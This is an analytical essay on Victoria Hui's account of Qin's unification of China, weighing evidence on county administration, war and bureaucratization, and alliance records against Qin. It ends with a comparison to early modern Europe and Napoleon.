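Statistics do not clearly support the claim that Qin was more thorough. *Appendix for “State Formation and Bureaucratization”*, the online supplement to Chen's study, estimates how many recorded counties each state had founded per thousand square miles. Up to 395 BC, the figure is 0.38 for Jin and its successors and 0.27 for both Chu and Qin. Qin's figure falls to 0.22 by 308 BC as its territory grows.

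These figures are weak evidence against Hui too. The borders are estimates, and 123 of the 193 Qin counties in Chen's data have no known date. Sima Qian gives two totals for the counties of 350 BC, 31 in one chapter and 41 in another. A count of counties also cannot show how much control officials had over the people in them. Documents can show this, but far more of Qin's laws have turned up than its rivals'. The grave of a Chu legal official at Baoshan, from 316 BC, contained records about the registration of people, so Qin was not the only state that kept track of its subjects. Thoroughness is still a plausible explanation of Qin's success, but historians would need archives from Wei or Qi like the one at Liye to test it properly.

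### Did war create the bureaucracy?

Hui assumes that competition between states drove the reforms. The sociologists Edgar Kiser and Yong Cai made a more specific case for this. In *War and Bureaucratization in Qin China* (2003), they asked why Qin developed a partly bureaucratic government about two thousand years before European states did. They used agency theory, which studies how someone can get others to work for him when he cannot watch everything they do. Premodern rulers usually had to govern through nobles, who had their own land and soldiers and were hard to replace.

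Kiser and Cai argue that an unusually long period of severe warfare left China's aristocracy extremely weak, and that this was the main difference between Qin and other states and empires. The wars also led to better roads and produced trained, disciplined men who could work as officials. But Qin's rulers still could not supervise their officials well, which Kiser and Cai think is why the rulers relied on severe punishments and redundant posts, and why only the top of the administration became bureaucratic.

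The sociologist Dingxin Zhao (2004), in *Spurious Causation in a Historical Process*, objected that large-scale warfare, the supposed cause of bureaucracy, came after it. Large-scale warfare did not begin until 405 BC, and he found that fifteen of the twenty Warring States wars with more than 20,000 reported casualties took place between 317 and 256 BC. By then, bureaucracy had already spread in two waves, the first in the seventh century BC, mainly in Chu, and the second between about 450 and 350 BC.

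As evidence for the first wave, Zhao counts at least 64 official titles in Chu during the Spring and Autumn period. He also describes a wall-building project of 598 BC that was finished in thirty days, as planned, after officials had worked out the labour, food, earth and tools it would need.

He explains the second wave by a crisis inside the states. The rulers of Jin had granted conquered land to nobles, so war strengthened the nobles until their quarrels paralysed the state. Jin conquered seventeen states from the seventh century BC to 593, but only three between 592 and 453. The three families that divided Jin knew from experience what powerful nobles could do to a ruler, so they appointed officials on merit instead. Their reforms made larger armies possible, which alarmed their neighbours into reforming too.

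In their reply to Zhao, Kiser and Cai point out that they had measured war by its duration, its frequency, the size of armies relative to the population and the worst casualties, while he looked only at casualties. Wars were in progress in about 75 percent of the years between 722 and 222 BC, and many small wars can wear down a nobility as effectively as a few large ones. They also date the first reforms to 445 BC in Wei, 403 in the state of Zhao, 390 in Chu, 384 in Qin, 357 in Qi and 355 in Han, so only Wei's came before 405.

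Kiser and Cai reject the first wave altogether. Tsarist Russia had many titles because its nobles were obsessed with precedence, and Egypt built the pyramids without what Kiser and Cai call a bureaucracy, which requires salaried officials who are appointed on merit and supervised under written rules. They think the interests of the families that divided Jin changed once those families became rulers. The families could then act against the nobility because it was too weak to stop them.

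Each side seems partly right. All six reform programmes began before the cluster of very bloody wars, which gaps in Sima Qian's sources may exaggerate, so deaths on that scale cannot have caused them. Longer and smaller wars could have weakened the nobles, as Kiser and Cai say. But such wars preceded almost everything that happened in these centuries, so the order of events cannot show whether they mattered. Jin also fits their argument poorly, because three of its six great families disappeared in fights with the other three. Civil conflict, rather than foreign war, therefore caused much of the shortage of nobles there.

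Zhao's claim that no major new wave of bureaucracy followed the mid-fourth century may be the most useful part of the exchange for Hui's theory. In this account, Qin then extended its existing system to the land it conquered. If so, its victories did not produce the reforms, which partly answers Castro's worry that the theory is circular.

### Where rulers appointed officials and where they granted fiefs

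Chen argues that the same ruler put some districts under appointed officials as counties and gave others to vassals as fiefs because counties were better for attack and fiefs for defence.

In her model, a ruler hands a district to an agent. A vassal owns the district and keeps all its tax income, *t*. A county official receives only a share of that income, *λt*, as a wage. If an enemy of strength *e* invades, the agent chooses how much to spend on defence, *m*, and wins with probability

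*m* / (*m* + *e*)

An agent who loses dies and gets nothing. If he has an income of *y* at stake, he does best by spending √(*ey*) − *e*, or nothing if that is negative. He therefore fights harder when he has more to lose.

In an invented example, the district yields 100, the official's wage is 36 and the enemy's strength is 16. The vassal spends 24 and wins 60 percent of the time, while the official spends 8 and wins a third of the time. If the enemy's strength rises to 36, the vassal still spends 24 and wins 40 percent of the time, but the official does not fight at all. A ruler who grants a fief gives up the district's taxes, so a fief makes most sense where holding the place is worth more to him than its income, as with a mountain pass.

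Attack works differently because the agent can refuse to take part. A vassal who refuses keeps his land and his income of 100, while an official who refuses loses his post and has only what he can earn elsewhere, say 9. If the enemy's strength is 16 and either agent would receive 36 percent of the plunder, the vassal joins only when the plunder is worth at least 267, but the official joins when it is worth about 36. The ruler can therefore send county officials on campaigns that vassals would refuse to join.

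Chen tested these predictions on Jin and Chu between 772 and 496 BC, because they are the only two states with dated records of both kinds of district. She counted a district as a border district if it lay within 30 miles of the border or of a foreign enemy, roughly a day's walk for a horse. Strong neighbours were Jin, Chu, Qin, Qi and the peoples outside the Zhou system. The appendix gives these averages:

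| | 58 counties | 37 fiefs |
|---|---|---|
| On the state's border | 52% | 78% |
| Next to a strong neighbour | 16% | 54% |
| Next to a weak neighbour | 41% | 32% |

Chen then ran regressions that compared districts within the same state and, in some versions, controlled for terrain, suitability for millet and rice, and whether the district was founded early or late. A border district was 25 to 30 percentage points more likely than an inland one to be a fief. For border districts with a strong neighbour, the gap was 39 to 40 points, while a weak neighbour made no detectable difference. On the map, most of Jin's fiefs form a barrier in the west against Qin and several non-Zhou peoples, while its counties tend to lie inland or face the weaker states of the central plain.

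To study attacks, Chen compared the number of campaigns near each district before and after it became a county. Afterwards, the state launched about 0.29 more attacks per decade 51 to 150 miles away, but the number within 50 miles did not increase. She describes the increase as roughly 25 percent over an average of 1.23. The averages in the appendix, 1.06 around counties and 0.85 around fiefs, would make it closer to 30 percent. In a second test, she assumed that the five or ten nearest districts supplied the troops for each attack. Under that assumption, county armies travelled 12 to 20 miles further than fief armies.

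Chen accepts that powerful nobles probably forced rulers to grant some fiefs, since top officials or their sons received 14 of the 37. But if these nobles could also choose the location, they should have taken the safer places. Four of their 14 fiefs had no strong neighbour (29 percent), compared with six of the 18 that went to less prominent men (33 percent). The other five went to rulers' sons and foreign princes, and none of these fiefs had a strong neighbour. With numbers this small, the comparison can rule out only a large difference.

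The finding about defence seems stronger than the one about attack. Chen does not know which districts sent troops to which wars. She uses distance as a stand-in for low profit, since armies far from home needed more supplies, but some distant targets may have been rich. A ruler might also have founded counties as bases for a campaign he was already planning, in which case attacks would have increased even if officials were no more obedient than vassals. Comparing each district with itself over time does not remove this problem, because the ruler's plans can also change over time.

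Rulers did not always control their counties. Zhao notes that noble families gradually took over even the counties in Jin. The data in the regressions end in 496 BC, 140 years before Shang Yang's reforms, and include no districts in Qin. The regressions suggest that rulers in two earlier states used counties and fiefs for different purposes, but they cannot show that counties helped Qin conquer its rivals.

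If the pattern did continue into the Warring States period, it would give a more specific reason why states in danger struggled to reform. Those that most needed to defend themselves would have had to give land and troops to vassals. Zheng and Song, which lay between stronger powers, fit this well, as each has only one county on record. But Wei, which had potential enemies on every side, does not fit, and Zhao suggests that this position may be why it was the first to reform thoroughly. Chen's own data include 14 counties that Wei founded between 394 and 308 BC, compared with seven for Han and five for the state of Zhao.

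Chen suggests that counties had become cheaper to run by then because more literate men of modest birth were competing for posts. These men had fewer alternatives than nobles, so they would accept worse terms. In Jin and Chu, county magistrates were already about 30 percentage points more likely than fief-holders to come from a minor clan or no clan. But a larger supply of willing officials would have helped all seven states, so it does not explain why Qin overtook Wei, which had started its reforms about sixty years before Qin.

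## The record of wars and alliances, 356 to 221 BC

If Qin's reforms made it as strong as Hui believes, it should have attacked more often after 356 BC and won most of its wars. If balancing was weak, few alliances should have formed against it. Hui tested these predictions by counting wars, using Jack Levy's rule that a war counts if at least one great power took part.

| | 656–357 BC | 356–221 BC |
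|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 161 | 95 |
| Wars that Qin began | 11 (7%) | 51 (54%) |
| Average time between wars that Qin began | 27 years | 2 years 8 months |

Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it began after 356 BC (92 percent) and three of the five in which it was attacked. Other states responded to the 51 attacks with only eight alliances. Qin defeated or dissolved five of them, and the three that beat it did not stop its rise. In 27 of the period's 95 wars (28 percent), the six other states attacked one another.

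### How far to trust the numbers

The counting rule affects the results because states could lose their great-power status. In Hui's account, Han and Wei lost theirs in 293 BC and Qi in 284. A war between Han and Wei in 280 BC would not count, but an attack by Qin on either of them would. Hui acknowledges that she underestimates how often the six states fought each other, and she probably overestimates Qin's share of the wars for the same reason.

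Gaps in the chronicles could have the same effect. Suppose the chronicles omit 20 wars that Qin began before 356 BC and 40 that other states began afterwards. Qin's share would then rise from 17 to 38 percent, instead of from 7 to 54. That smaller increase would still be hard to dismiss.

The win rate is weaker evidence of Qin's strength, because an attacker chooses when to fight. Leijia Wu observes in *A Study on the Battle of Changping* that Qin usually avoided battle when the odds were poor. In 283 BC, its army approached the capital of Wei but withdrew when Zhao and Yan sent troops. The win rate depends partly on whether such withdrawals count as defeats.

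Like Qin, Zhao won most of the wars it started. Wu lists 16 campaigns between 306 and 265 BC in which Zhao, alone or with allies, attacked other eastern powers. The outcomes of three are unknown, and Zhao lost only one of the other 13, when Qin rescued the state under attack. A success rate of 92 percent may therefore be due as much to good choice of targets as to superior armies.

### Eight alliances against Qin

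The strategy of uniting the weaker states against Qin emerged in the 330s and 320s BC. It was called *hezong*, or "vertical", because those states lay roughly along a north–south line. Qin responded with *lianheng*, the "horizontal" strategy of splitting its opponents and dealing with them one at a time. Hui and *Balancing in Ancient China* both count eight coalitions against Qin, but Hui classes three as successful and *Balancing in Ancient China* classes four.

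| Date (BC) | Members | Rivals that stayed out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Qi | Failed |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Zhao, Chu, Yan | Succeeded |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Qi, Zhao, Chu, Yan | Failed |
| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Chu | Succeeded |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Failed |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Han, Yan, Qi | Succeeded |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Qi | Succeeded |
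| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Qi | Failed |

No coalition ever included all six rivals, and some members did very little. In 318 BC, Chu and Yan joined a coalition but sent no troops. The membership is also sometimes uncertain. Wu, for example, adds Zhao and the smaller state of Song to the coalition that fought Qin in 296 BC. That coalition made Qin return land to Han and Wei, so an alliance could achieve something when its members fought.

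The list leaves out smaller rescues, several of which worked. Besides the relief of Wei in 283 BC, Wu records that Zhao defeated a Qin army in 269 while Wei threatened its rear, and that Qin withdrew from Zhao in 265 when Qi sent help. If Hui's eight responses are also formal coalitions, her count understates how often states balanced.

### How Qin overtook Wei, Chu and Qi

Qin was still the weaker side in its first important success. In 341 BC Qi had just crushed Wei's army, and Qin took the opportunity to invade. Hui recounts that Qin's commander doubted he could win a battle, so he invited Wei's commander to his camp to negotiate peace, took him prisoner and seized territory with little fighting. She thinks this reversed the balance of power between the two states. Qin certainly lost less this way than it would have in a battle, but Qi's victory had already done much to weaken Wei, and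 Qin might have gained the land without the trick.

By 312 BC the two strongest states, Qi and Chu, were allies. Qin's king offered Chu's king 600 *li* of land to abandon Qi. Chu's king accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Furious, he launched two badly planned campaigns against Qin. Qi did not intervene, and Chu lost both campaigns, along with 600 *li* of land and two cities.

This is Hui's best example of how a promise of gain can split an alliance. But the figures are suspiciously neat, with 600 *li* promised, 6 delivered and 600 lost. Chu could have quarrelled with Qi and lost to Qin even if a storyteller invented the numbers. The same caution applies to Hui's quotation from the diplomat Zhang Yi, who supposedly told Qin's king that *hezong* was impractical because even blood brothers fight over money.

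Qin destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei in 293 BC, but it did not catch up with Qi until 288. In 284, Qin joined Yan, Han, Zhao and Wei in an attack that nearly destroyed Qi. *Balancing in Ancient China* describes Yan as the most determined of the five, because it wanted revenge for Qi's interference in its civil strife. Qi's king had also frightened his other neighbours by constantly trying to expand.

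The ruin of Qi complicates the claim that balancing was weak. Five states combined against a powerful and aggressive neighbour and broke its power, as Waltz would expect. But one of the five was Qin, and their success removed the only state that could still match Qin. Hui writes that Qin became the "unmistakable threat" only after this war. By then Han, Wei and Qi were much less able to resist it.

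### The truce with Zhao and the battle of Changping

Zhao was still strong. It had reformed its army in 307 BC, creating an independent cavalry, but had used its new strength to conquer the medium-sized state of Zhongshan and expand in the north. In 279 BC Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu without fighting on two fronts. Zhao agreed. Qin then took Chu's capital and, by Hui's account, the western half of its territory.

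Hui presents the truce as a failure to balance, because Zhao stood aside when it should have known better. Wu's chronology makes the decision look more reasonable. Qin had attacked Zhao in each of the three previous years and taken several towns, and no other state had helped Zhao. In the short run, Zhao benefited from the truce, which ended those attacks and left it free to take land from Qi and Wei. But the truce also let Qin cripple the one state that was planning to attack Qin.

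Qin and Zhao fought again over Shangdang, a highland region belonging to Han. In 262 BC Qin cut the region off from the rest of Han, whose king agreed to give it up in return for peace. Shangdang's governor offered it to Zhao instead. According to Sima Qian, the governor reasoned that Qin would then attack Zhao, which would push Zhao and Han into an alliance. Zhao accepted the region and its seventeen walled towns. But in 261 Qin attacked near Han's capital, which deterred Han from intervening, so Zhao had to fight alone.

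The Qin and Zhao armies met at Changping in 260 BC. Zhao's general, Lian Po, suffered several defeats and took up a defensive position. The king of Zhao replaced him with Zhao Kuo, who went on the attack. Qin's new commander, Bai Qi, pretended to retreat, then sent 30,000 men to cut off the pursuing army. After 46 days of siege, the Zhao troops were starving. Zhao Kuo died trying to break out, and his men surrendered. Bai Qi is said to have killed some 400,000 of them and spared the 240 youngest.

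In Hui's version, Qin had failed to win by force for two years, so it bribed officials at Zhao's court to have the capable Lian Po dismissed. Wu finds this hard to believe, because Zhao's royal family knew Zhao Kuo well and did not need rumours to judge him. Lian Po had also lost seven senior officers in about three months, so Qin was already winning and had little reason to want him replaced. Wu also argues that the fighting at Changping began only in 260, so there was no two-year stalemate to break.

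If Wu is right, Changping is good evidence for *lianheng* but not for the power of bribery. Zhao had spent decades attacking Qi, Wei and Han, and none of them came to its aid.

### Counting the dead

The sources put Zhao's total loss at Changping at 450,000. Wu reports that the historian Derk Bodde found it implausible that an army should lose 50,000 men in months of fighting and then 400,000 at the end, and that Mark Lewis also considers the total exaggerated. Wu defends the figure, arguing that "soldiers" included porters, cooks and probably refugees from Shangdang. Support workers could far outnumber soldiers in later Chinese wars, as in the Huaihai campaign of 1948–49, when 5.43 million peasants provided logistical support for about 600,000 Communist regular soldiers.

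Even with this broad definition, the number is hard to accept. Hui cites an estimate that the Warring States had about 20 million people in total. If Zhao had a seventh of them, 450,000 dead would be nearly one in six of its people, including women and children. Yet Zhao held its capital, Handan, through a long siege that began the following year.

Classical texts report more than 1.5 million deaths among Qin's enemies in major battles between 356 and 236 BC, according to a tally on the website Weapons and Warfare. Changping accounts for nearly a third of that total. Archaeologists have found signs of a great battle there but no evidence of a mass burial of 400,000 people. Qin rewarded its soldiers for killing enemies, so they and their officers had a reason to exaggerate. The figures probably do show that battles became much bloodier, which several historians accept, but they are too unreliable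 to measure how much each defeat weakened a state.

### Two alliances that beat Qin

The siege of Handan alarmed the other states. Chu and Wei sent armies, and in 257 BC they and Zhao drove Qin back across the Fen River. According to Wu, Qin lost nearly everything it had gained in the previous eight years.

Hui nevertheless writes that Qin held about half of the system's territory by the end of this war, and that its six rivals could no longer match it even together. The territorial claim could still be right, since Qin had taken western Chu long before. But holding half the land does not show that Qin was as strong as its rivals combined, because that land may not have held half the people or soldiers.

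It also conflicts with the events of 247 BC, when Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan and Chu defeated Qin again and pursued its army westwards. Hui acknowledges this in a footnote, where she warns against treating estimates of relative strength as destiny. For the first time in an alliance against Qin, a single general, from Wei, commanded the whole allied force. This removed much of the danger that each army would wait for the others to fight.

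Hui writes that Qin recovered by bribing officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up. The traditional history uses the same plot for Lian Po and for Li Mu, the general who defended Zhao in its last years. This may be because Qin reused a method that worked or because storytellers reused a popular plot. A simpler explanation for the alliance's collapse is that its members had achieved their immediate aim. In Wu's view, such alliances never lasted once direct pressure from Qin had eased.

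### Why the six states neither united nor caught up

For about seventy years after Qin's reforms, it was not obvious which state the others should fear most. Qin could plausibly claim that it only wanted to regain its old place among the great powers. Qi was the leading power after 341 BC, so opposing Qin too early could have helped Qi.

The six states could also gain more from each other than from Qin. Wu lists Zhao in 16 campaigns against other eastern powers from 306 to 265 BC, but in only one attack on Qin. Wu thinks Zhao was making up for land it had lost to Qin. *Balancing in Ancient China* finds the same pattern more generally, so a Qin victory over one state often led to an attack on another. In 251 BC, Yan attacked Zhao, which had barely recovered from Changping and the siege of Handan. These wars gave Qin easy opportunities to invade.

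They also help explain why Qi stayed out of the last three coalitions. Qi adopted a policy of neutrality after it was nearly destroyed in 284 BC, and it had little reason to rescue neighbours such as Zhao, which fought half of its 16 campaigns against Qi.

Free-riding made it harder to stop Qin. In 268 BC Qin attacked the town of Huai in Wei, and Zhao, Qi and Chu sent troops. The three armies approached but let Qin take the town. Wu suggests that Zhao cared less about Huai than about places near its own capital, and that Qi and Chu would not act unless Zhao did.

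The philosopher Han Fei, who lived late in the period, thought that a state would be ruined whether it submitted to Qin or helped others resist. Submitting would mean giving up land until none was left, while repeatedly rescuing weak neighbours would exhaust the state's army. He was right that balancing against Qin strained a state's resources, but the victories of 257 and 247 BC suggest that it was less hopeless than he believed.

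*Balancing in Ancient China* offers another explanation, that Qin avoided breaking a taboo. States accepted that a defeated power might lose towns, but they punished any attempt to annex a major state whole. Wei and Qi made such attempts and met strong coalitions, while Qin took land in pieces and met weaker ones. Qin later befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones, so the distant states felt safer. Hui notes the same piecemeal expansion but explains it by logistics, since each new piece of land became a supply base for the next campaign.

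The chapter's own data give the taboo only limited support. All three coalitions against Wei and Qi succeeded, but Qin was a member of each, an advantage that no coalition against Qin could have. Of the eight coalitions against Qin, two responded to a violent annexation, and one of those succeeded. Three of the other six succeeded, so the success rate was one half either way.

Imitation failed because Qin's rivals, which had already introduced reforms of their own, were in no position to do so again after 284 BC. By then, all except Zhao had suffered disastrous defeats. Hui adds that Qin deliberately killed enemy soldiers in large numbers. This probably contributed to the decline of Han and Wei, which became so demoralised that they gave up land without fighting. But Zhao resisted at Handan even after a massacre of its soldiers, so the killing did not always have the effect Qin wanted.

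### When the outcome became close to certain

Sima Qian could not explain Qin's victory by its virtue, armies or geography and, as Pines points out, concluded that Heaven must have helped. Modern historians have looked for a turning point instead, and their answers differ partly because they ask different questions.

In the chapter *The Dynamics of International Politics in Ancient China* (2005), Hui says balancing predominated until about 300 BC. Wu thinks the balance broke in 284, when Qi's defeat left no single state able to match Qin. Lewis dates the break to the battle of Changping in 260, and thinks no alliance could last long after it. Wu objects that alliances beat Qin twice after Changping, though Lewis could reply that neither alliance lasted.

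Hui argues that unification became "more or less inevitable" only after the alliance of 247 BC fell apart. This fits the record better than an earlier date. Qin was stronger than each of its rivals and so the most likely to win, but they could still reverse its gains when they fought together. After 247 they fought together once more, in 241, and failed.

Pines (2024), in *Serving All-under-Heaven*, gives another reason to doubt the early dates. He argues that the large territorial states of the Warring States period were consolidating internally, which is easy to overlook because we know how the period ended. An observer in 300 BC could reasonably have expected several stable kingdoms to survive.

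The final campaigns began in 236 BC. By then Han and Wei had each shrunk to the size of a single Qin prefecture, and Chu and Zhao had lost about half of their peak territory. Qin gave up piecemeal expansion and set out to conquer whole states, while paying large bribes to keep their neighbours from helping. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. Qin turned each into new prefectures and counties.

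Qin still lost battles in these years. Li Mu defeated its armies in 233 and 232 BC, and Chu destroyed most of an invading force of about 200,000 men. Qin replaced that force with one of 600,000, by the traditional figures. Earlier in the century, defeats like these might have encouraged other states to join the fight against Qin, but now no other state did.

Qin's strategist Li Si seems to have been less confident of Qin's victory than later historians. He urged the king to act quickly because the other states might recover and form another *hezong* alliance, which even a king of his ability could not overcome. The speech may be a later invention, and an adviser who wants a war has reason to stress the danger of delay. If it is genuine, at least one well-informed person thought in about 236 BC that Qin could still miss its chance. Unification was probably the most likely outcome after Changping,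 but it became close to certain only once Qin had begun to absorb whole states without facing a new alliance.

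## The comparison with Europe from 1495 to 1815

No European state conquered all its rivals, as Qin had done by 221 BC. France and the Habsburgs both tried to dominate the continent after 1495, and Napoleon came much closer, but Europe still had several great powers after his final defeat in 1815. Followers of Waltz treat the survival of several great powers as the normal result of competition, but Hui argues that for most of the period Europe's would-be conquerors weakened themselves.

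### Pairing two unlike systems

Researchers who want to know why two cases ended differently usually choose cases that are alike in everything except one suspected cause. Ancient China and early modern Europe were at opposite ends of Eurasia and about two thousand years apart, so they fail this test. Hui replies that the test would restrict researchers mostly to comparing neighbouring countries. She follows Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly, who recommend pairing very different cases. The researcher looks for the same causal mechanisms in both, then asks how local conditions made those mechanisms produce different results.

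Hui also avoids asking why the balance of power failed in China, because the question assumes that Europe is normal and that something went wrong elsewhere. She is equally wary of the opposite view, that China is unique and European theories cannot apply to it. She follows the historian Bin Wong, who recommends looking at each case from the standpoint of the other. This means asking why China did not stay divided, as Europe did, and why no European state conquered the rest, as Qin did in China.

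The second question is more unusual, and it leads Hui to look for things European rulers could have done but did not. This is useful because historians of Europe rarely have a reason to ask why Louis XIV did not govern like Shang Yang. It is also risky because any difference from Qin can start to look like a reason for failure.

### Hired armies, loans and sold offices

The first European powers to seek domination were France and the Habsburgs, the family that ruled Spain, Austria and the Netherlands in the early sixteenth century. Hui contrasts them with Chu, Qi and Jin, which gradually raised larger armies from their own people, while the French and Habsburg rulers hired soldiers through military contractors.

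Contractors sent their bills every month, but taxes came in slowly and in small amounts through the year. The growing use of artillery widened this gap. Rulers often could not pay, and then their soldiers mutinied or the contractor surrendered to the enemy. Even soldiers who had been paid were hard to use, because commanders could not trust them to carry out complicated manoeuvres or trust one contractor to help another.

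Both courts covered the gap with loans and the sale of offices, and both were constantly close to bankruptcy. They could usually beat weaker neighbours but rarely held what they took. Many wars therefore ended with borders little changed, and the larger states seldom had to fear for their survival. The historian Paul Kennedy compares France and the Habsburgs to exhausted boxers who cling to each other because neither can finish the fight.

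Charles VII of France, who fought to recover his kingdom from the English in the Hundred Years' War, created Europe's first standing army in 1445, with twenty companies of heavy cavalry. He also raised taxes sharply. Hui thinks Europe might have followed a more Chinese path if Charles's successors had continued these reforms. But Charles also kept mercenaries in the infantry and went on selling offices. When his successors invaded Italy in 1494, they relied on these easier methods.

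Later kings found it so hard to change course because reform required money up front. Suppose a king sold an office for 1,000 livres, and its holder took 100 livres a year out of public revenue. Abolishing the office would save the king 100 livres a year, but he would first have to refund the 1,000, which would take ten years to recover. A king at war could not wait that long, so he would sell another office. Debts worked in a similar way, since a king could not recover the taxes he had signed away without repaying his creditors in full. Each war therefore made reform more expensive and left less money to pay for it.

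France's rivals, above all the Habsburgs, adopted the same expedients. This is a problem for the idea of a selection equilibrium. For roughly 150 years, competition between the two strongest powers in Europe did not eliminate an ineffective way of raising armies, apparently because both used it. In her later chapter, Hui writes that war "deformed the state" in early modern Europe, whereas it had built states in China.

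Hui finds a second difference, in tactics. European rulers subverted and assassinated one another, but they rarely broke diplomatic rules without a decent excuse, and she says they never slaughtered defeated armies on Qin's scale. They were less restrained towards the peoples of their colonies. She suggests that norms may explain some of the restraint within Europe, but that rulers there also needed the states they defeated as future allies.

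The sociologist Dingxin Zhao doubts that this contrast is real. In *在西方比较历史方法的阴影下* ("In the Shadow of Western Comparative-Historical Methods"), a review of Hui's book, Zhao (2006) points out that Chinese warfare became so cruel only late in the Warring States period. European warfare also grew more brutal by Napoleon's time, and far more so by the Second World War. On this view, Hui is comparing a late stage of one system with an early stage of the other.

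### Prussia and Revolutionary France

The first European state in Hui's account to resemble Qin was Brandenburg-Prussia, a small north German power that had suffered badly in the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. It had sold fewer offices and taken on fewer debts than the older powers, so it had less to undo. Its rulers began building up their administration in the mid-seventeenth century, and in 1740 Prussia defeated Austria. Russia carried out similar reforms and defeated Sweden in 1709. Austria followed with half-hearted reforms. Later in the eighteenth century the three powers divided up Poland, a large state that disappeared much as the weaker Chinese kingdoms had.

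Prussia also shows that the two cases are not fully independent. Jesuit missionaries had sent admiring accounts of Chinese administration to Europe, and a work by one of them, Matteo Ricci, had appeared in five European languages by 1648. Hui cites the historian Herrlee Creel, who traced Europe's first written civil service examination, held in Berlin in 1693, to Chinese inspiration. One examination cannot account for Prussia's rise, but if Prussian reformers were partly copying China, their reforms are weaker evidence that war leads states to develop the same institutions independently.

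The French Revolution went much further. It abolished the old expedients along with the monarchy, and the new government ruled its territory directly, conscripted soldiers from the whole population and created a national tax system. Conscripts cost much less than mercenaries and fought better. Promotion by merit helped Napoleon to rise, and he was a gifted diplomat as well as a gifted general. Several times he organised most of Europe against a single isolated enemy, which is close to what Qin had done under *lianheng*. Hui thinks that by 1810 he was close to bringing Europe under a single empire, as Qin had done in China.

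### Why Napoleon failed where Qin succeeded

Hui gives six reasons why he did not get there.

| | Qin | Napoleonic France |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Could draw on centuries of other states' reforms and stratagems | Had to invent most of its methods within about twenty years |
| Visibility | Seemed for decades to be one ambitious state among several | Alarmed every other power with a revolution |
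| Conquered land | Took over working counties and prefectures | Found much weaker administrations to take over |
| Manpower | Relied on the people under its own rule | Relied heavily on allies |
| Defeated enemies | Killed their soldiers in large numbers | Left them able to rebuild |
| Rivals' finances | Faced no state with a system of public credit | Faced Britain, which could borrow cheaply and pay others to fight |

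Several of these reasons are causally linked. France alone could not supply enough men and money, so Napoleon needed allies and could not cripple a defeated state that he might need as an ally the following year. Defeated states therefore kept the means to recover, and Prussia and Austria rearmed quickly once they turned against him. In Spain, soldiers whose army he had disbanded became guerrillas and fought the French occupation.

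The evidence for the Chinese half of this contrast is weaker than Hui suggests. Pines (2016), in *Review of Zhao Dingxin. The Confucian-Legalist State*, rejects Zhao's claim that Qin's massacres caused a demographic disaster among its neighbours. He cites a mid-third-century BC chapter of the *Book of Lord Shang* that describes Wei and Han as badly overcrowded, with more than half of their people living in caves dug into river banks and the edges of ponds. The chapter's author wanted Qin to attract immigrants from these states, so he had a motive to exaggerate. The crowding may also have come from Qin's seizure of their land, and a crowded state can still lack trained soldiers. Even so, a shortage of people does not seem to be why Wei and Han failed to recover.

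It is also debatable how much France suffered from being an obvious threat. Hui acknowledges that several scholars, including Paul Schroeder and Randall Schweller, think balancing against Napoleon was very weak, and many states did join him for long periods. She answers that Britain at least was determined to stop him, even if only for selfish reasons, and that Qin never faced such a persistent opponent. That seems right, but it means the strength of European balancing depended heavily on one state. Britain's determination does not show that alarm at the Revolution made states in general more willing to resist.

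Political scientists disagree about whether balancing or his own overexpansion defeated Napoleon. John Vasquez takes the second view. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole system of states, rather than lead it, must eventually attack his allies and the neutral states. Qin did this as well, but it left distant states until last and could fight them without help. Napoleon attacked Russia while he still depended on Prussian and Austrian troops.

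### Two armies of 600,000

Hui illustrates the difference in manpower with two invasions. Between 226 and 223 BC, Qin sent 600,000 men against Chu, all raised from its own population. Napoleon assembled as many to invade Russia in 1812, but allies provided half of them. Yet France had about 25 million people, while one estimate puts the population of all the Warring States together at about 20 million.

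If Qin ruled half of those 20 million people, its army was 6 percent of its population. Napoleon's 300,000 French soldiers were only 1.2 percent of his. Taken literally, these figures mean that Qin mobilised five times as large a share of its population as Napoleon did.

But the Chinese figure is traditional and may include porters and labourers. If it is three times too high, Qin's rate falls to 2 percent. Napoleon was also fighting in Spain in 1812, so the army in Russia was only part of his forces. If France had as many men in Spain and elsewhere as in Russia, its rate rises to 2.4 percent, and Qin's lead disappears. We therefore cannot conclude from these numbers that Qin put a larger share of its population in the army than France did.

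The comparison is better based on who commanded the soldiers' loyalty. By the 220s BC, many of the people under Qin's rule lived on land it had taken from other states. Xi, the official whose tomb at Shuihudi contained Qin's laws, lived in territory that had belonged to Chu until about 278 BC, though his family may have been settlers from Qin. Qin enrolled him for service in 246 BC. No king of Chu could order men from this territory to change sides. Napoleon's Prussian and Austrian troops still had their own rulers, who withdrew them after the disaster in Russia. So even if both armies were smaller than the sources claim, Qin's was less likely to fall apart after a defeat.

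### How borrowing could strengthen a state

Britain is the hardest case to fit into the contrast between self-strengthening reforms and self-weakening expedients. Borrowing had helped to ruin France and the Habsburgs, but Britain borrowed on a huge scale and still became stronger. It used its wealth to lure away Napoleon's allies.

The difference was how the state paid its lenders. Around 1700, Britain developed a system of public credit, borrowing from a broad public and paying the interest from taxes. Lenders who expected the state to pay did not need to take over its revenue as security.

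Suppose two states each collect 10 million a year in taxes, and each borrows 20 million for every war and never repays the principal. Lenders trust the first state and charge it 4 percent, so each war adds 0.8 million to its annual interest. They distrust the second and charge it 12 percent, so each war adds 2.4 million. After three wars, the first state still has 7.6 million a year to spend and may be ready for a fourth, while the second has 2.8 million and may be unable to fight again. If the second state's lenders also insist on collecting some of its taxes themselves, it gradually loses the officials it would need to raise more.

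Hui therefore counts British credit as a self-strengthening reform. In her later chapter, she lists England, the Dutch Republic, Sweden and Prussia as the states that found a better model, which Revolutionary France then copied.

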